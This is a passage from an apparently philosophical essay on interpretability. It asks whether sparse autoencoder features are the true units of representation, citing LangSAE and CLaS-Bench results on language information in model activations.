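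Real tasks aren't independent either, and successes at them can share a cause other than true features. The small dictionaries P and Q both reconstruct every vector in their plane, so both would succeed at any task that depended only on the plane. Accurate reconstruction would explain all those successes, and a structuralist or a pragmatist can accept that explanation without supposing that either pair of directions is correct.

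Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, a method that removes information about a text's language from its representation, so that a search can match documents by meaning across languages. In CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, researchers strengthen that information instead. Both uses depend on the networks representing language in their activations, and a realist can reasonably treat this as the common cause of their success. On CLaS-Bench, however, a method that used the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while a similar method that used SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so this isn't a clean comparison of units, but it gives a realist no reason to think that SAE features are the units in which the model represents language.
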